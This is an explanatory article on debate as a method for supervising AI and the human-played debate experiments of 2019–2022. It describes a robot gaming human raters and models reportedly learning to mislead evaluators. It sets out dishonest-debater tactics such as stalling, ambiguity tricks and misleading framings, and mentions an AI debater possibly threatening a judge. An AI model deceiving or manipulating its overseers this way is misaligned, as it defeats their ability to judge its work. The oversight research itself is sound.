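# Human-judged debate experiments on physics and reading-comprehension questions, 2019–2022

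## Why researchers had people play the part of AI debaters

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two debaters defend rival answers to a question, and a judge who knows less about it than they do decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They wanted AI systems as debaters and a person as judge, but in the main experiments between 2019 and 2022, people played all three parts.

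Debate was proposed in response to a problem with how developers train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This rewards whatever looks good to the rater, so it rewards good answers only when the rater can tell the difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls human approval "a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour". OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example. Human raters were teaching a simulated robot to grasp an object, and the robot learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers could see what had gone wrong, so they were able to help the raters judge depth by adding thick white lines to the scene.

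It is less clear how much this affects ordinary language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three minutes to check a model's answers about long texts. In one version of the experiment, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before the model was trained on feedback and 65% afterward, though the model had barely become more accurate. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that may account for much of the result. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, the effect did not appear.

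### The 2018 proposal

People can demonstrate some tasks and can recognise when others, which they cannot do themselves, are done well. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving gave a gymnastic flip as an example of the second kind. A harder case is an answer that looks fine but contains a flaw the person would never spot alone. The person might see the flaw at once if another system pointed it out, but that objection could itself be mistaken, so something would have to point out the flaw in it, and so on. Irving said that this regress had looked like "ridiculous epicycles" until AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, showed how well machine learning could handle two-player contests. A system that finds flaws in an answer and a system that finds flaws in those objections are opponents in such a contest.

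Under the debate protocol, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making brief statements until they reach a limit. The judge then reads the whole exchange and names the winner, following an instruction such as "choose whoever said the most useful true thing". One debater's win is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), so neither gains by letting the other's mistakes pass. Developers would train the debaters by having them play against copies of themselves and rewarding wins. After training, a user could skip the argument and take the opening answer, since the best opening move is an answer that would survive the debate.

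Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues presented it as an empirical question whose answer might vary between settings.

"AI safety via debate" uses the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice says that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bali wins. Alice and Bob deliberately leave out nearly everything one could say about the two places, because the full tree of points and counterpoints is too large to show anyone. If each debater always picks the most damaging reply, the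 single path they take through the tree is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about who had the better position.

This makes the game stricter than human conversation. A debater who abandons an argument loses. For example, if Alice had switched to Hawaii at her second turn, Bob should have won, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. A debater also wins by exposing a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments, however many others the opponent has made. Irving and colleagues suspected that human judges would find these rules unnatural and might still believe a liar's more moving point after the other debater had refuted a weaker one.

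The theoretical case for debate is an analogy with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the analogy, the judge is a fast algorithm. If it can only check a single proposed answer, it can solve the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify once found. Judging a debate between perfect players lets it solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Most theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP. The debate result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

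Counting prime numbers shows how strong the result is and how much it depends on that assumption. Suppose Alice claims to know exactly how many primes there are below 2 to the power of 100, and Bob says she is wrong. Alice must then give separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range, which must add up to her original figure. If that figure is false, at least one of the two totals is also false, and Bob says which. They then split that half in the same way, and after about a hundred rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. The judge only has to do some addition and one test of primality, but Bob has to know the true counts to tell which half is wrong at every step.

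Irving and colleagues offered the theorem only as an analogy, and later theorists have criticized its assumption that debaters are unbounded. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call the assumption too strong and add that an earlier protocol that relaxed it could solve only a more limited class of problems. Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, call unbounded debaters "of course unrealistic". Irving had made the same point in the Future of Life Institute interview. If one debater claims that there are no black swans when exactly one exists, the opponent should reply by pointing to it, but if the opponent is too weak to find it, the false claim stands.

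The 2018 paper reported one experiment, which had no human participants. The judge was a program that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. The researchers then had two debating programs, which could see the whole image, take turns choosing the pixels. The honest debater argued for the true digit and the dishonest debater for a false one. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, even though the researchers scored each image using whichever of the nine false digits worked best for its opponent. The figure fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater did not have to commit to a digit in advance. However, the debaters could show only real pixels, and the judge, unlike a person, could not be prejudiced, struggle with vocabulary or misunderstand the question.

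### The case for human debaters

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued for studying the human side of the problem directly. Amanda Askell, a philosopher then at OpenAI, had already made much of the case in a 2018 talk in London. One practical reason for using human debaters was that the language models of the day could not argue well enough to debate, so, as Askell told the audience, people would stand in for them while researchers tested the judges. That reason no longer applies. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides before human judges.

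The other reason, which has held up better, is that an experiment with three people contains no machine learning, so if it fails, the fault lies with the judges, the rules or the human debaters. Irving and Askell expected its lessons to remain useful even if the techniques changed: "The algorithms may change; humans will not." They also thought a negative result would be valuable because it would leave time to try something else. They said they lacked the training to run such studies well, and they wrote the paper partly to recruit people who had it.

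Researchers framed the question for these experiments as "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" To answer it, they need skilled debaters, so they have to let debaters practise against each other and keep the ones who win before they measure the judges. It would be easier to pair up ordinary people, tell one of each pair to lie, and count how often the honest one wins. But most people have little practice at sustained lying, and many dislike it. Honest debaters could win easily, and researchers would learn nothing about an AI system that had trained on millions of debates and kept whatever worked. If researchers change the task, they may have to start over with new debaters.

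Debate experiments can show that a protocol fails more conclusively than they can show that it works. One dishonest strategy that wins reliably shows that the protocol fails for that task and that judge, but a long run of honest wins may only mean that nobody has yet found a lie that would win. Irving and Askell's main worry about the whole programme was that experiments might lead researchers to approve a scheme that does not work.

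They also listed what a good test question needs. Five of their requirements matter for the experiments that followed:

- The experimenters know the true answer. Without it they cannot score the judge.
- The false answer is plausible. If the truth is obvious, honest debaters win for uninteresting reasons.
- The debaters know more than the judge. Otherwise one could simply ask the judge.
- A full proof of the answer is too long to fit in the debate. A debater who can write out the whole case has no need of an opponent, and the exchange tests nothing about debate.
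- The judge can check some facts. Two people who have watched a coin land cannot usefully debate the result before someone who has not seen it, because every statement either of them makes is equally easy to invent.

They also wanted to exclude "tells", such as a tone of voice or a long pause while someone makes up a lie, because an AI debater would not have them. They wanted enough questions and participants for proper statistics, and ideally realistic subjects. They did not expect one experiment to meet every requirement. Questions have to be hard enough that a lie could be believed, but easy enough to have an agreed answer. A physicist who knows enough to debate a difficult problem may also be very bad at deceiving anyone about it.

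Finally, Irving and Askell conjectured that debate acts as an amplifier. It would improve the judgments of people who drop a bias when someone points it out, and of people who can check facts but do not know where to look. But a judge who enjoys hearing a bias confirmed would reward the debater who confirms it, and training would then produce more such arguments. If they are right, debate improves the judgments of people above some level of ability and worsens those of people below it. Askell called this level the "positive amplification threshold" and described it in terms of both rationality and goodness.

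Nobody knew whether ordinary people were above or below the threshold. Irving and Askell admitted that the idea was only an intuition. The region between success and failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much from question to question that even strong judges would often fall short. They hoped experimenters could find or train "superjudges", by analogy with psychologist Philip Tetlock's "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals. The conjecture also limits what any single experiment can prove, because debate might fail with one group of judges but succeed with better ones.

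There is still no clean test of whether judges need a minimum level of skill for debate to help them. In a study by Carro and colleagues, based on 507 decisions by human judges, debate raised people's accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single adviser argue for one answer did not help. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 slipped from about 85% to 79%, though that drop was not statistically significant. The judges who knew least therefore gained most, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum level of prior knowledge. But knowing the answer beforehand is different from being good at weighing arguments, and the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic, so the results provide little evidence about a minimum level of judging skill.

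### Two informal trials

OpenAI's researchers tried the all-human version on themselves before they recommended it to others. They built a website for a game in which two debaters argue over whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. Both debaters see the picture, but the judge sees a blank screen. One debater argues for the correct animal and the other for the wrong one. They can say anything and draw rectangles to point to parts of the picture. Each may also reveal one pixel to the judge per game, and these pixels are the only information the judge receives that can't be a lie.

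Being able to reveal one pixel helps an honest debater more than it seems to. Suppose Alice, who is honest, says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot deny the green, because she could reveal it, so he says that it is a blade of grass and the animal is a dog lying on a lawn. Alice answers that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle, but the green does not. Bob now needs another lie that fits the first two. Eventually they disagree about the colour of one spot, and Alice reveals that pixel. If Bob does not use his own pixel to challenge a claim about a colour, he has effectively admitted that the claim is true.

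Honest players usually won, and Irving and colleagues found it "extremely difficult to lie", but they published no counts. The game meets some of the requirements much better than others. It has a known truth, a judge who knows almost nothing and an endless supply of questions, but the judge can very easily expose a liar without weighing any arguments. For example, the judge can ask each debater to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds, because the honest debater just looks while the liar has to invent. According to OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the company's summary of the paper, the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar. An AI system might invent details as fast as it could read them off, so Irving and Askell were wary of running a full version without a more careful design.

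The other trial used experts and a lay judge, and it went wrong. The debaters argued over whether the problem classes P and BPP are probably equal. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve quickly, and BPP contains those it can solve quickly using random choices, with a small chance of error. The debaters could point to a snippet of a mathematical definition on Wikipedia, but not to any page that answered the question. To minimize tells, they wrote a complete transcript with little input from the layperson in the room, then showed it to several other lay judges.

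Even the layperson who had been present throughout picked the liar. Irving, the honest debater, explained why in the Future of Life Institute interview. Early on, he had paraphrased the question, and the judge had understandably misread his wording. The judge said little, so Irving did not realize this during the debate. He spent all of it defending what looked to the judge like a harder position than the one he held, so the liar could win without doing anything clever.

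So the researchers ran another debate, in which the judge could interrupt, about how fast a quantum computer can solve boolean satisfiability, the task of deciding whether any inputs to a logical circuit make its output true. The liar said that a known algorithm does it in roughly N² steps for N inputs. The honest debater said that the number of steps almost certainly grows exponentially. The judge asked for definitions, admitted to being lost at several points and chose which line of argument to pursue. The honest debater conceded that the liar's opening figures were right, and that finding the later error would take a calculation neither of them had done. They continued without it. The honest debater then demanded the exact operation that the algorithm repeats, and quoted the one sentence of Wikipedia that the rules allowed, on the requirement that the probabilities of all outcomes add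 up to one. The liar's operation violated that requirement. The liar replied that the numbers could be rescaled after each step, and the debaters reached the word limit soon afterwards.

All the judges, including several who only read the transcript, identified the liar. Irving and Askell did not treat this as data, and it would be weak evidence anyway. It was a single debate on a question with no proven answer, and the later readers could see the first judge's questions and reactions.

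They concluded from the two debates that the structure of a debate matters a great deal, and in particular that the judge should speak. The drawback is that the liar also learns whatever the judge reveals. Irving accepted this. If a protocol is safe only because a malicious debater understands the judge poorly, he said in AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), "I don't feel that safe." By then he considered the silent judge in the 2018 proposal a mistake. He had hired the researcher Beth Barnes to run the human experiments at OpenAI.

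## OpenAI's free-text debates of 2019 and how judges were misled

OpenAI's team ran its first debates in the second half of 2019. Its main members were Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang, and they treated the problem as one of hiring experts. If a layperson pays a physicist more for answers that look better, the physicist can earn the money with lazy or wrong answers. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues in February 2020, described their search for rules under which the expert does best by being right.

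### From baselines to a 90% target

In the earliest debates, the two debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters (roughly 60 words) at a time. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and compare their accuracy with two baselines. The easier baseline was how often workers picked the right answer before reading anything. The harder one was how often they picked it after reading a single explanation, which might defend the right answer or the wrong one. Judges could beat the easier baseline just by learning some physics from the debate, while beating the harder one would suggest that having an opponent argue back helps.

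The team dropped this plan because Mechanical Turk workers try to finish tasks as fast as possible, and careful judgements were hard to get even after screening for able people. The researchers also suspected that judges and debaters needed to talk to each other, as Irving and Askell had concluded from their own trials, so they switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, "even with very smart and motivated judges" who spent about an hour. The team could no longer attribute the failures to judges who rushed or couldn't ask questions.

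The researchers then stopped using baselines and set a threshold instead. Judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide, and everyone involved should feel that whoever defends the wrong answer is at a fundamental disadvantage. In the theoretical models, the honest debater has such an advantage because they can always steer towards the flaw in the opponent's argument. A small statistical edge over a baseline would not show that debates between people have the same property, and it might disappear as soon as the liars improved. The threshold was also much quicker to check, which mattered because the team wanted to change the rules often. Comparing accuracy with a baseline takes a large number of judgements, but a handful of debates can be enough to show that a protocol doesn't reach 90%.

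The drawback of the 90% target is that it does not measure whether debate helps. If judges would be right 40% of the time on their own and 70% of the time after a debate, the debate would be a large benefit but would still miss the target. So Barnes and colleagues' report that their debates did not work does not show that the judges would have done just as well without them.

It is also impossible to tell how far short the debates fell, because the team's write-ups give targets, rules and example exchanges but no table of accuracy. The team did most of its testing internally, with some paid contractors, and in at least one debate Barnes played both sides. Barnes told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that "experiments is a slightly strong word", and called the work "fiddling around" with people who pretended to be the AI models.

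The team ran debates repeatedly. If they failed, it tried to describe the problem precisely and wrote a new rule to address it. If they succeeded, it would try to break the protocol with more debates, harder questions and bounties. The process could end with a protocol that survived the most devious liars the team could find, or with a clear reason why debate cannot work for some class of questions. This is a sensible way to discover how debates go wrong, but it provides little evidence about how often they do.

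### Choosing the questions

The team also tried questions about a text that the debaters could read in full, while the judge saw only limited quotes. Barnes and colleagues published no results from this task and settled on physics puzzles, partly because the puzzles depend on concepts that judges find unfamiliar and confusing. A judge who has not read a story can usually understand a missing fact once someone supplies it, but a judge who knows no physics can read a true sentence about displacement and not know what follows from it. The researchers thought debate would have to cope with this second kind of ignorance to be useful.

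The puzzles came from *Thinking Physics*, L. C. Epstein's book of short, tricky problems that need little calculation. One of the team's favourites was about melting icebergs. A reader of the book, neorich, posted a version of it to a physics forum under the title *Icebergs in Baths*. Three baths are full to the brim, and an iceberg floats in each. One iceberg contains an air bubble, one a pocket of unfrozen water, and one an iron railway spike. What happens to the water level in each bath when the ice melts?

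Walorski's *If you had an iceberg in a bathtub and it melted* explains that a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water. A kilogram of plain ice therefore pushes aside a kilogram of water. Some of the ice sticks out above the surface because ice takes up more room than the same weight of water. When the ice melts, it becomes a kilogram of water, which exactly fills the space the ice took up below the surface, so the level stays the same.

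A pocket of unfrozen water changes nothing, since everything in the iceberg ends up as water anyway. The book explains the air bubble by imagining it moved to the top of the iceberg, which leaves the weight, and so the water level, the same. Popping the bubble there doesn't change the weight either and leaves an ordinary iceberg, so this bath also stays full to the brim. The level goes down in the bath with the iron spike. While the ice is carrying it, an 800-gram spike pushes aside 800 millilitres of water, but once it sinks it pushes aside only its own volume, about 100 millilitres, because iron is about eight times as dense as water.

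neorich accepted the answers for the water and the spike but not the one for the air. Air has weight, neorich argued, so the iceberg must push aside a little extra water to hold the air up. When the ice melts, the air floats away and only the weight of the ice goes back into the bath, so the level must fall. Others on the forum replied that this would be true only of compressed air. Air at ordinary pressure weighs no more than the air that would otherwise fill the same space. If the bubble were open at the top, it would simply be a dent in the ice, and a dent does not weigh an iceberg down. neorich had read the book's argument, thought it seemed reasonable, and still believed the wrong answer. A dishonest debater could use neorich's argument almost unchanged.

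The iceberg question is a good example of what the team wanted. Like Irving and Askell, Barnes and colleagues looked for questions that can fool the judge but not the debaters, and they wanted even smart, attentive judges to fail often. The experimenters had to understand the problem well enough to follow which claims were true and how they supported one another. The team was interested in answers that depend on several lines of reasoning, so it wanted questions that no simple argument could settle. It avoided questions that needed much formal mathematics because it was fairly confident that debate would work there. It also wanted the debaters to know why the answer was right, and everyone who understood the problem to agree on it. The researchers generally looked for "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't", because that makes it easier to see exactly where the problem is.

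A question about slinkies, the coiled spring toys, failed because the debaters did not understand the answer. Videos show beyond doubt what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why. An honest debater could only have asserted that it happens. The team did not expect debate to work in such cases and dropped the question. That was reasonable for an early test, but a lot of expert knowledge is similar. For example, a rule of thumb may have worked every time someone tried it, although nobody can say why. Barnes told Filan that debate is bad at getting at such knowledge, or at least extremely inefficient.

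Other questions turned out to have more than one defensible answer. The team discovered this when it tried to argue for the wrong answer and found a fairly reasonable case for it. The researchers hoped that rewording the question would often fix this, but even a long explanation might leave some doubt about what it was asking. The team later added a "question-definer", whom the debaters could ask what the wording meant. *Debate update*, a December 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano, describes this role and also reports the problem of obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither debater can locate. The question-definer does not see the debate or the answer and should know about as much physics as a judge. They can read other problems from the same set to learn which simplifications those problems usually make. Without a question-definer, debaters might spend the whole debate arguing about definitions,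 and the researchers would learn nothing about physics debates.

### How dishonest debaters escaped

Debate works only if the honest debater can focus on the flawed part of the opposing argument and the result then depends on that part. Otherwise a liar can get away with false claims, because nobody will examine them closely. Irving had expected honest debaters to manage this. In the Future of Life Institute interview of March 2019, he imagined a liar who says that quantum computers can solve every problem in NP. When the honest debater asks for an algorithm, the liar says that maybe there is one. Irving thought the liar would probably lose at that point. In the free-text debates a few months later, dishonest debaters often avoided such questions and kept going.

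Barnes and colleagues published one such exchange about the icebergs. The honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same after melting if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place. This was a good question because an air bubble is just a region of very low density. The opponent would have had to either say yes and concede most of the dishonest case, or say no and explain why the arrangement of the ice matters when the water it displaces depends on its total weight.

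The dishonest debater instead replied, "What do you mean by the density varying?" and asked whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant. The debater then asked the honest debater why the answer was the same for "A" and "W", presumably the icebergs with air and with water, when their densities were different.

According to Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand in order to stall, and added the new question to try to gain control of the debate. Answering it would use up part of the honest debater's 350-character turn on the opponent's subject, but ignoring it would look evasive. The judge cannot mark down everyone who asks for clarification, because honest debaters need to ask for it too. Irving had lost the debate about P and BPP because the judge misread one of his phrases and nobody clarified it.

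Dishonest debaters also ignored questions or called them too vague to answer. This did them little harm, because judges found it hard to keep track of which questions and objections had been dealt with. Many debates never narrowed to a specific point, and each side instead repeated slightly different versions of its most persuasive argument.

Filan asked Barnes whether the trouble was just that people find such exchanges hard to follow, and Barnes thought it was "a bit more fundamental than that". Suppose two physicists are arguing about a problem you do not understand at all, and each says that the other's argument has a flaw. However closely you follow the wording, you can't tell which alleged flaw to look into, so you have to guess. This may be why an hour with an able judge was not enough. The debaters do know which flaw is real, and the team next wrote structured rules that tried to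 use that knowledge.

Some dishonest arguments contained no false statements. The debater broke the problem down in a misleading way, then made true statements that led to the wrong answer within that framework. The sincere mistake neorich made about the air bubble has the same form. Air has weight, a floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the air escapes when the ice melts. Each step sounds like a sentence from a textbook, but the conclusion is wrong because the argument leaves out the air around the iceberg. An honest debater has no false claim to attack and has to attack the framework instead, which is hard to do in 350 characters when the judge doesn't know what a good framework would look like.

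This problem outlasted the free-text format. Barnes and Christiano found that when the rules made the honest debater pick one of the opponent's claims to dispute, a dishonest debater could ensure that every claim was true and only the implication was false. They had to add another rule to deal with this.

Debates also seemed to go worse when the dishonest debater made a compelling argument and the honest debater could only criticise it than when their roles were reversed. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, worried that these debates could have imbalances between attack and defence, as policy debate, a competitive form popular among American students, is known to have. The researchers were also concerned that speaking first or last might be an advantage. They decided that in future both debaters should move at the same time, and that each should have to make a positive case and get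 a chance to attack the other's.

The experiments did not test whether a debater could persuade a judge to ignore the instructions. Barnes told Filan that the team had basically assumed judges would follow them. In policy debate, some teams argue that judges are ethically obliged to vote for them, whatever the true answer to the question. An AI debater could try something similar, or could simply threaten the judge, and if that worked, the rest of the protocol would not help. Barnes still did not think the failures of ordinary argument, including "dismal" political debate, were strong evidence against the method. As far as Barnes could see, people had never tried very hard to design debate rules that favour the truth.

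### Selecting the judges

An evasive opponent or a misleading framework could fool even a careful judge, but the team also had trouble recruiting good judges. Those it found through Positly, an online service for finding research participants, made poor judgements. Barnes and Christiano thought this was at least partly because the judges were not paying attention or were poor at critical reasoning. They wrote a short screening test for both, and a physics quiz much easier than the debate questions. To qualify, a person had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one question on the physics quiz wrong.

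The screening test required a wrong answer because it was meant to find people who reason well but know little physics. A judge who could solve the iceberg problem alone would pick the right answer whatever the debaters said. Screening brought the judges closer to the people the method is meant for, who can think clearly about a subject but lack the expertise to settle it. One mistake is a loose standard, though, because someone might understand floating objects well and slip on a question about something else. And because the judges were selected, good results with them would not have shown that ordinary people could judge debates.

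In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* advertised for people to play the dishonest side. The team was again using judges from Mechanical Turk, but now had a procedure for selecting good ones. The judges got five minutes and judged only the final round. Most of the questions were harder ones from the first few sections of *Thinking Physics*, and the rest were puzzles and paradoxes about probability and statistics.

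Barnes wanted volunteers who were good at physics, "very good at argumentation and deception", and convinced that some dishonest strategy ought to win. They would face trained honest debaters, whom the team was recruiting at $30 an hour, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more. Irving and Askell had asked for practised debaters, and this plan came closer to that than the 2019 debates had. Barnes expected the first few volunteers mainly to find holes in the experimental rules. If the team could fix those and the protocol still seemed sound, the team would probably bring in more people to attack it or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

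## The rules OpenAI added: structured rounds and cross-examination

By the end of 2019, Barnes and colleagues had replaced free text with short rounds. Dishonest debaters had been evading questions by ignoring them or pretending not to understand them. Under the new rules, a debater had to respond to every objection, either by conceding it or by agreeing that it could decide the whole debate.

### How a round works

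Each round is about a claim and an objection to it. One debater defends the claim and the other defends the objection. In the first round, these are the two rival answers to the question. A round has five steps:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four supporting claims. Together with the claim or objection they support, these must fit into 250 characters, or about 40 words.
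2. Both debaters then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time. They can object to a particular claim or to the way the claims fit together. They can raise as many objections as they like, but only have 250 characters for all of them.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. If there are any challenged objections, one of them becomes the whole subject of the next round. The team called this step recursion. Whoever wins the new round wins the debate.
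5. The debate ends when no challenged objections remain or when it reaches its depth limit, a fixed maximum number of rounds. The judge then decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached or without it.

The judge can look at earlier rounds, but only to understand what the words in the last one mean. In a free-text debate, a debater could put one weak claim among several strong ones and hope the judge overlooked it. Under these rules, the opponent can object to the weak claim. If the debater concedes the objection, the judge considers the argument with the objection attached. If the debater challenges it, the weak claim may decide the whole debate.

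The team had not settled on a rule for choosing which challenged objection to pursue, so it temporarily let the dishonest debater choose. It made this rule deliberately conservative, because a protocol that favours honesty under it should also do so under a fairer one.

It was also unclear what a judge should conclude from a concession. If a debate ended early because nobody challenged anything, the team told the judge to assume that the conceded objections would probably have held up for the judge after a full debate, and that no other claim had an obvious flaw. Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that this was not quite right. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection that offers a better chance, even if the objection is probably wrong. The honest debater will challenge it only if doing so gives a better chance of winning than conceding. An honest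 debater might therefore concede a bad objection because it does little harm, and the judge would be wrong to treat the concession as a sign that the objection was good.

### Why judges assume that one debater is honest

The team told judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads. This makes judging much easier, because a debater loses if the judge finds compelling evidence that they lied, and the judge can accept anything both debaters agree on as true. Without this assumption, the judge would have to weigh the overall strength of two arguments about an unfamiliar subject, which Barnes and colleagues thought could be much harder than spotting a lie.

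With two AI debaters, the assumption could easily be false, since both might lie. The team argued that honesty is still the best strategy if the judge prefers the honest debater more than half the time against every possible dishonest strategy, even if the judge handles debates between two liars badly.

But it could matter for training, because a model will not be completely honest when it starts learning to debate. If judges reliably reward only complete honesty, the model may get no credit for lying less than its opponent, and so may never learn the honest strategy. Barnes and colleagues raised this problem but did not solve it. One reader of their post suggested that the more blatant of two liars would usually make a detectable slip first and lose, so training would still reward lying less. The reader added that this depends on how judges treat minor lies, since a debater caught lying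 will start arguing that the point was irrelevant.

### Counting the primes up to 20

The team's published example of the rules uses the easily checked question of how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The honest debater correctly says eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), while the dishonest debater says nine.

The dishonest debater has to support this total of nine with smaller claims, at least one of which must be wrong. If they correctly count four primes between 10 and 20, they have to claim that there are five up to 10, when there are only four. The honest debater objects to the figure of five, the dishonest debater challenges the objection, and the next round is about the primes up to 10.

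Now the dishonest debater has to split that claim as well. There are three primes up to 5, so the debater has to claim that there are two more "between 5 and 10". This lie is cleverer than the earlier ones because it is true on one reading. If that range includes 5, it does contain two primes, 5 and 7, but 5 has been counted twice, so the two groups no longer add up to the number of primes up to 10. If the range excludes 5, the groups add up properly, but the only prime in the second group is 7.

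Before choosing an objection, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of the signs <, > and =. The dishonest debater answers that it means more than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater therefore objects that there is only one prime in that range, and this becomes the last round. The judge sees the question, the answer and each debater's count of the primes, and only has to check the numbers 6 to 10. If the dishonest debater had said that the range includes 5, the honest debater would have objected to the structure of the argument instead, because the smaller claims would not have implied the larger one.

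### The ambiguity problem

The word "between" caused little trouble because one question settled its meaning. Ambiguity was much harder to deal with in the physics debates, and structured rounds made the problem more obvious. The judge of a late round sees only a small part of the argument and may not notice that a phrase meant something else two rounds earlier.

In the general form of this trick, a dishonest debater argues that X is true, that X implies Y, and therefore that Y is true. X can reasonably be read as either a weaker claim, which is true but doesn't imply Y, or a stronger claim, which implies Y but is false. The dishonest debater says they meant the weaker claim when the honest debater disputes X, and the stronger one when the honest debater disputes the step from X to Y. Philosophers call a similar trick the motte-and-bailey fallacy, after a type of castle whose defenders retreat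 from the pleasant courtyard to the fortified mound under attack.

Barnes and colleagues met this problem in the question about the iceberg with an air bubble. A dishonest debater argued that the bath would overflow because, once the air has gone, the iceberg floats lower and "its displacement increases". "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, or only the ice. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, because more of it is below the surface. But the air had been displacing water too, and the total amount displaced stays the same. The bath would overflow only if that total increased.

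The phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" has several other possible meanings:

- It can refer to the volume of ice below the surface or to the volume of water that the weight of the ice pushes aside. The second is larger, because it includes the space taken up by the air.
- Weight can mean mass times gravity or the force with which the iceberg actually presses down. These differ slightly because the surrounding air holds the iceberg up a little. The mistake that neorich made on the physics forum depends on this difference.
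- The iceberg displaces air as well as water.

An honest debater can explain this, but it takes a lot of words to say that the opponent earlier used the phrase to mean the total displacement and is now defending only a claim about the ice. Such explanations sometimes worked, but not reliably. The judge cannot simply punish ambiguity, because honest debaters have the same 250-character limit and will also say ambiguous things. Barnes and colleagues considered displacement a fairly easy concept and expected the problem to get much worse with less familiar ones.

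### Cross-examination

Barnes first considered making debaters write down every claim they might need before the debate started, so that they could not change their story later. This was unworkable because the opponent could take the argument in too many directions. Barnes told Filan that Christiano mentioned the difficulty to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested questioning a version of the debater who does not know what happened later in the debate.

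In cross-examination, a debater picks any earlier claim, objection or answer and writes a question about it of up to 200 characters. A copy of the debater who wrote the earlier statement, as they were immediately after writing it, replies in up to 200 characters. The debater who asked can then show the judge the question and answer in place of an argument. The judge doesn't see the rest of the questioning, so it takes up none of the judge's time.

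In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and the air or only the ice. The copy does not know which part of the argument is under attack, so it cannot choose the more convenient meaning. If it says only the ice, the honest debater disputes the inference that the water spills over. If it says the ice and the air, the honest debater disputes the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes instead of sinking.

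The copy could also answer at random, but the honest debater can ask the same question repeatedly (the team suggested about ten times) and show the judge an answer that contradicts the opponent's current claim. The dishonest debater must therefore either commit to one meaning, which exposes the flaw, or be visibly inconsistent.

The dishonest debater's remaining option is to be evasive. If the honest debater asks whether a claim is true and the copy says that the claim is badly framed, the dishonest debater cannot rely on that claim later, because the honest debater can show the judge the answer. Barnes and colleagues were hopeful about this argument but called it "hand-wavy", and they thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

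A dishonest debater could also use the choice of ten answers to find one clumsy reply from an honest opponent and present it as a contradiction. One reader asked whether honest debaters could seem to contradict themselves by, for example, using the same symbol for a quantity before and after squaring it, but thought that showing the judge the context would probably prevent this.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

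Cross-examination also makes debate more powerful in the complexity-theory analogy. The 2018 result covered problems in PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues extended it to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and that theorists believe is larger. The solution to a NEXP problem can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

A computation of 2ⁿ steps shows where the extra power comes from. The dishonest debater claims a false result, and a snapshot of the computer's memory at any moment is too long for the judge to read. If the snapshots were short, the honest debater could ask for the one halfway through, choose the half that contains an error, and repeat until a single step was left. Because the snapshots are long, the dishonest debater can only describe the halfway point vaguely.

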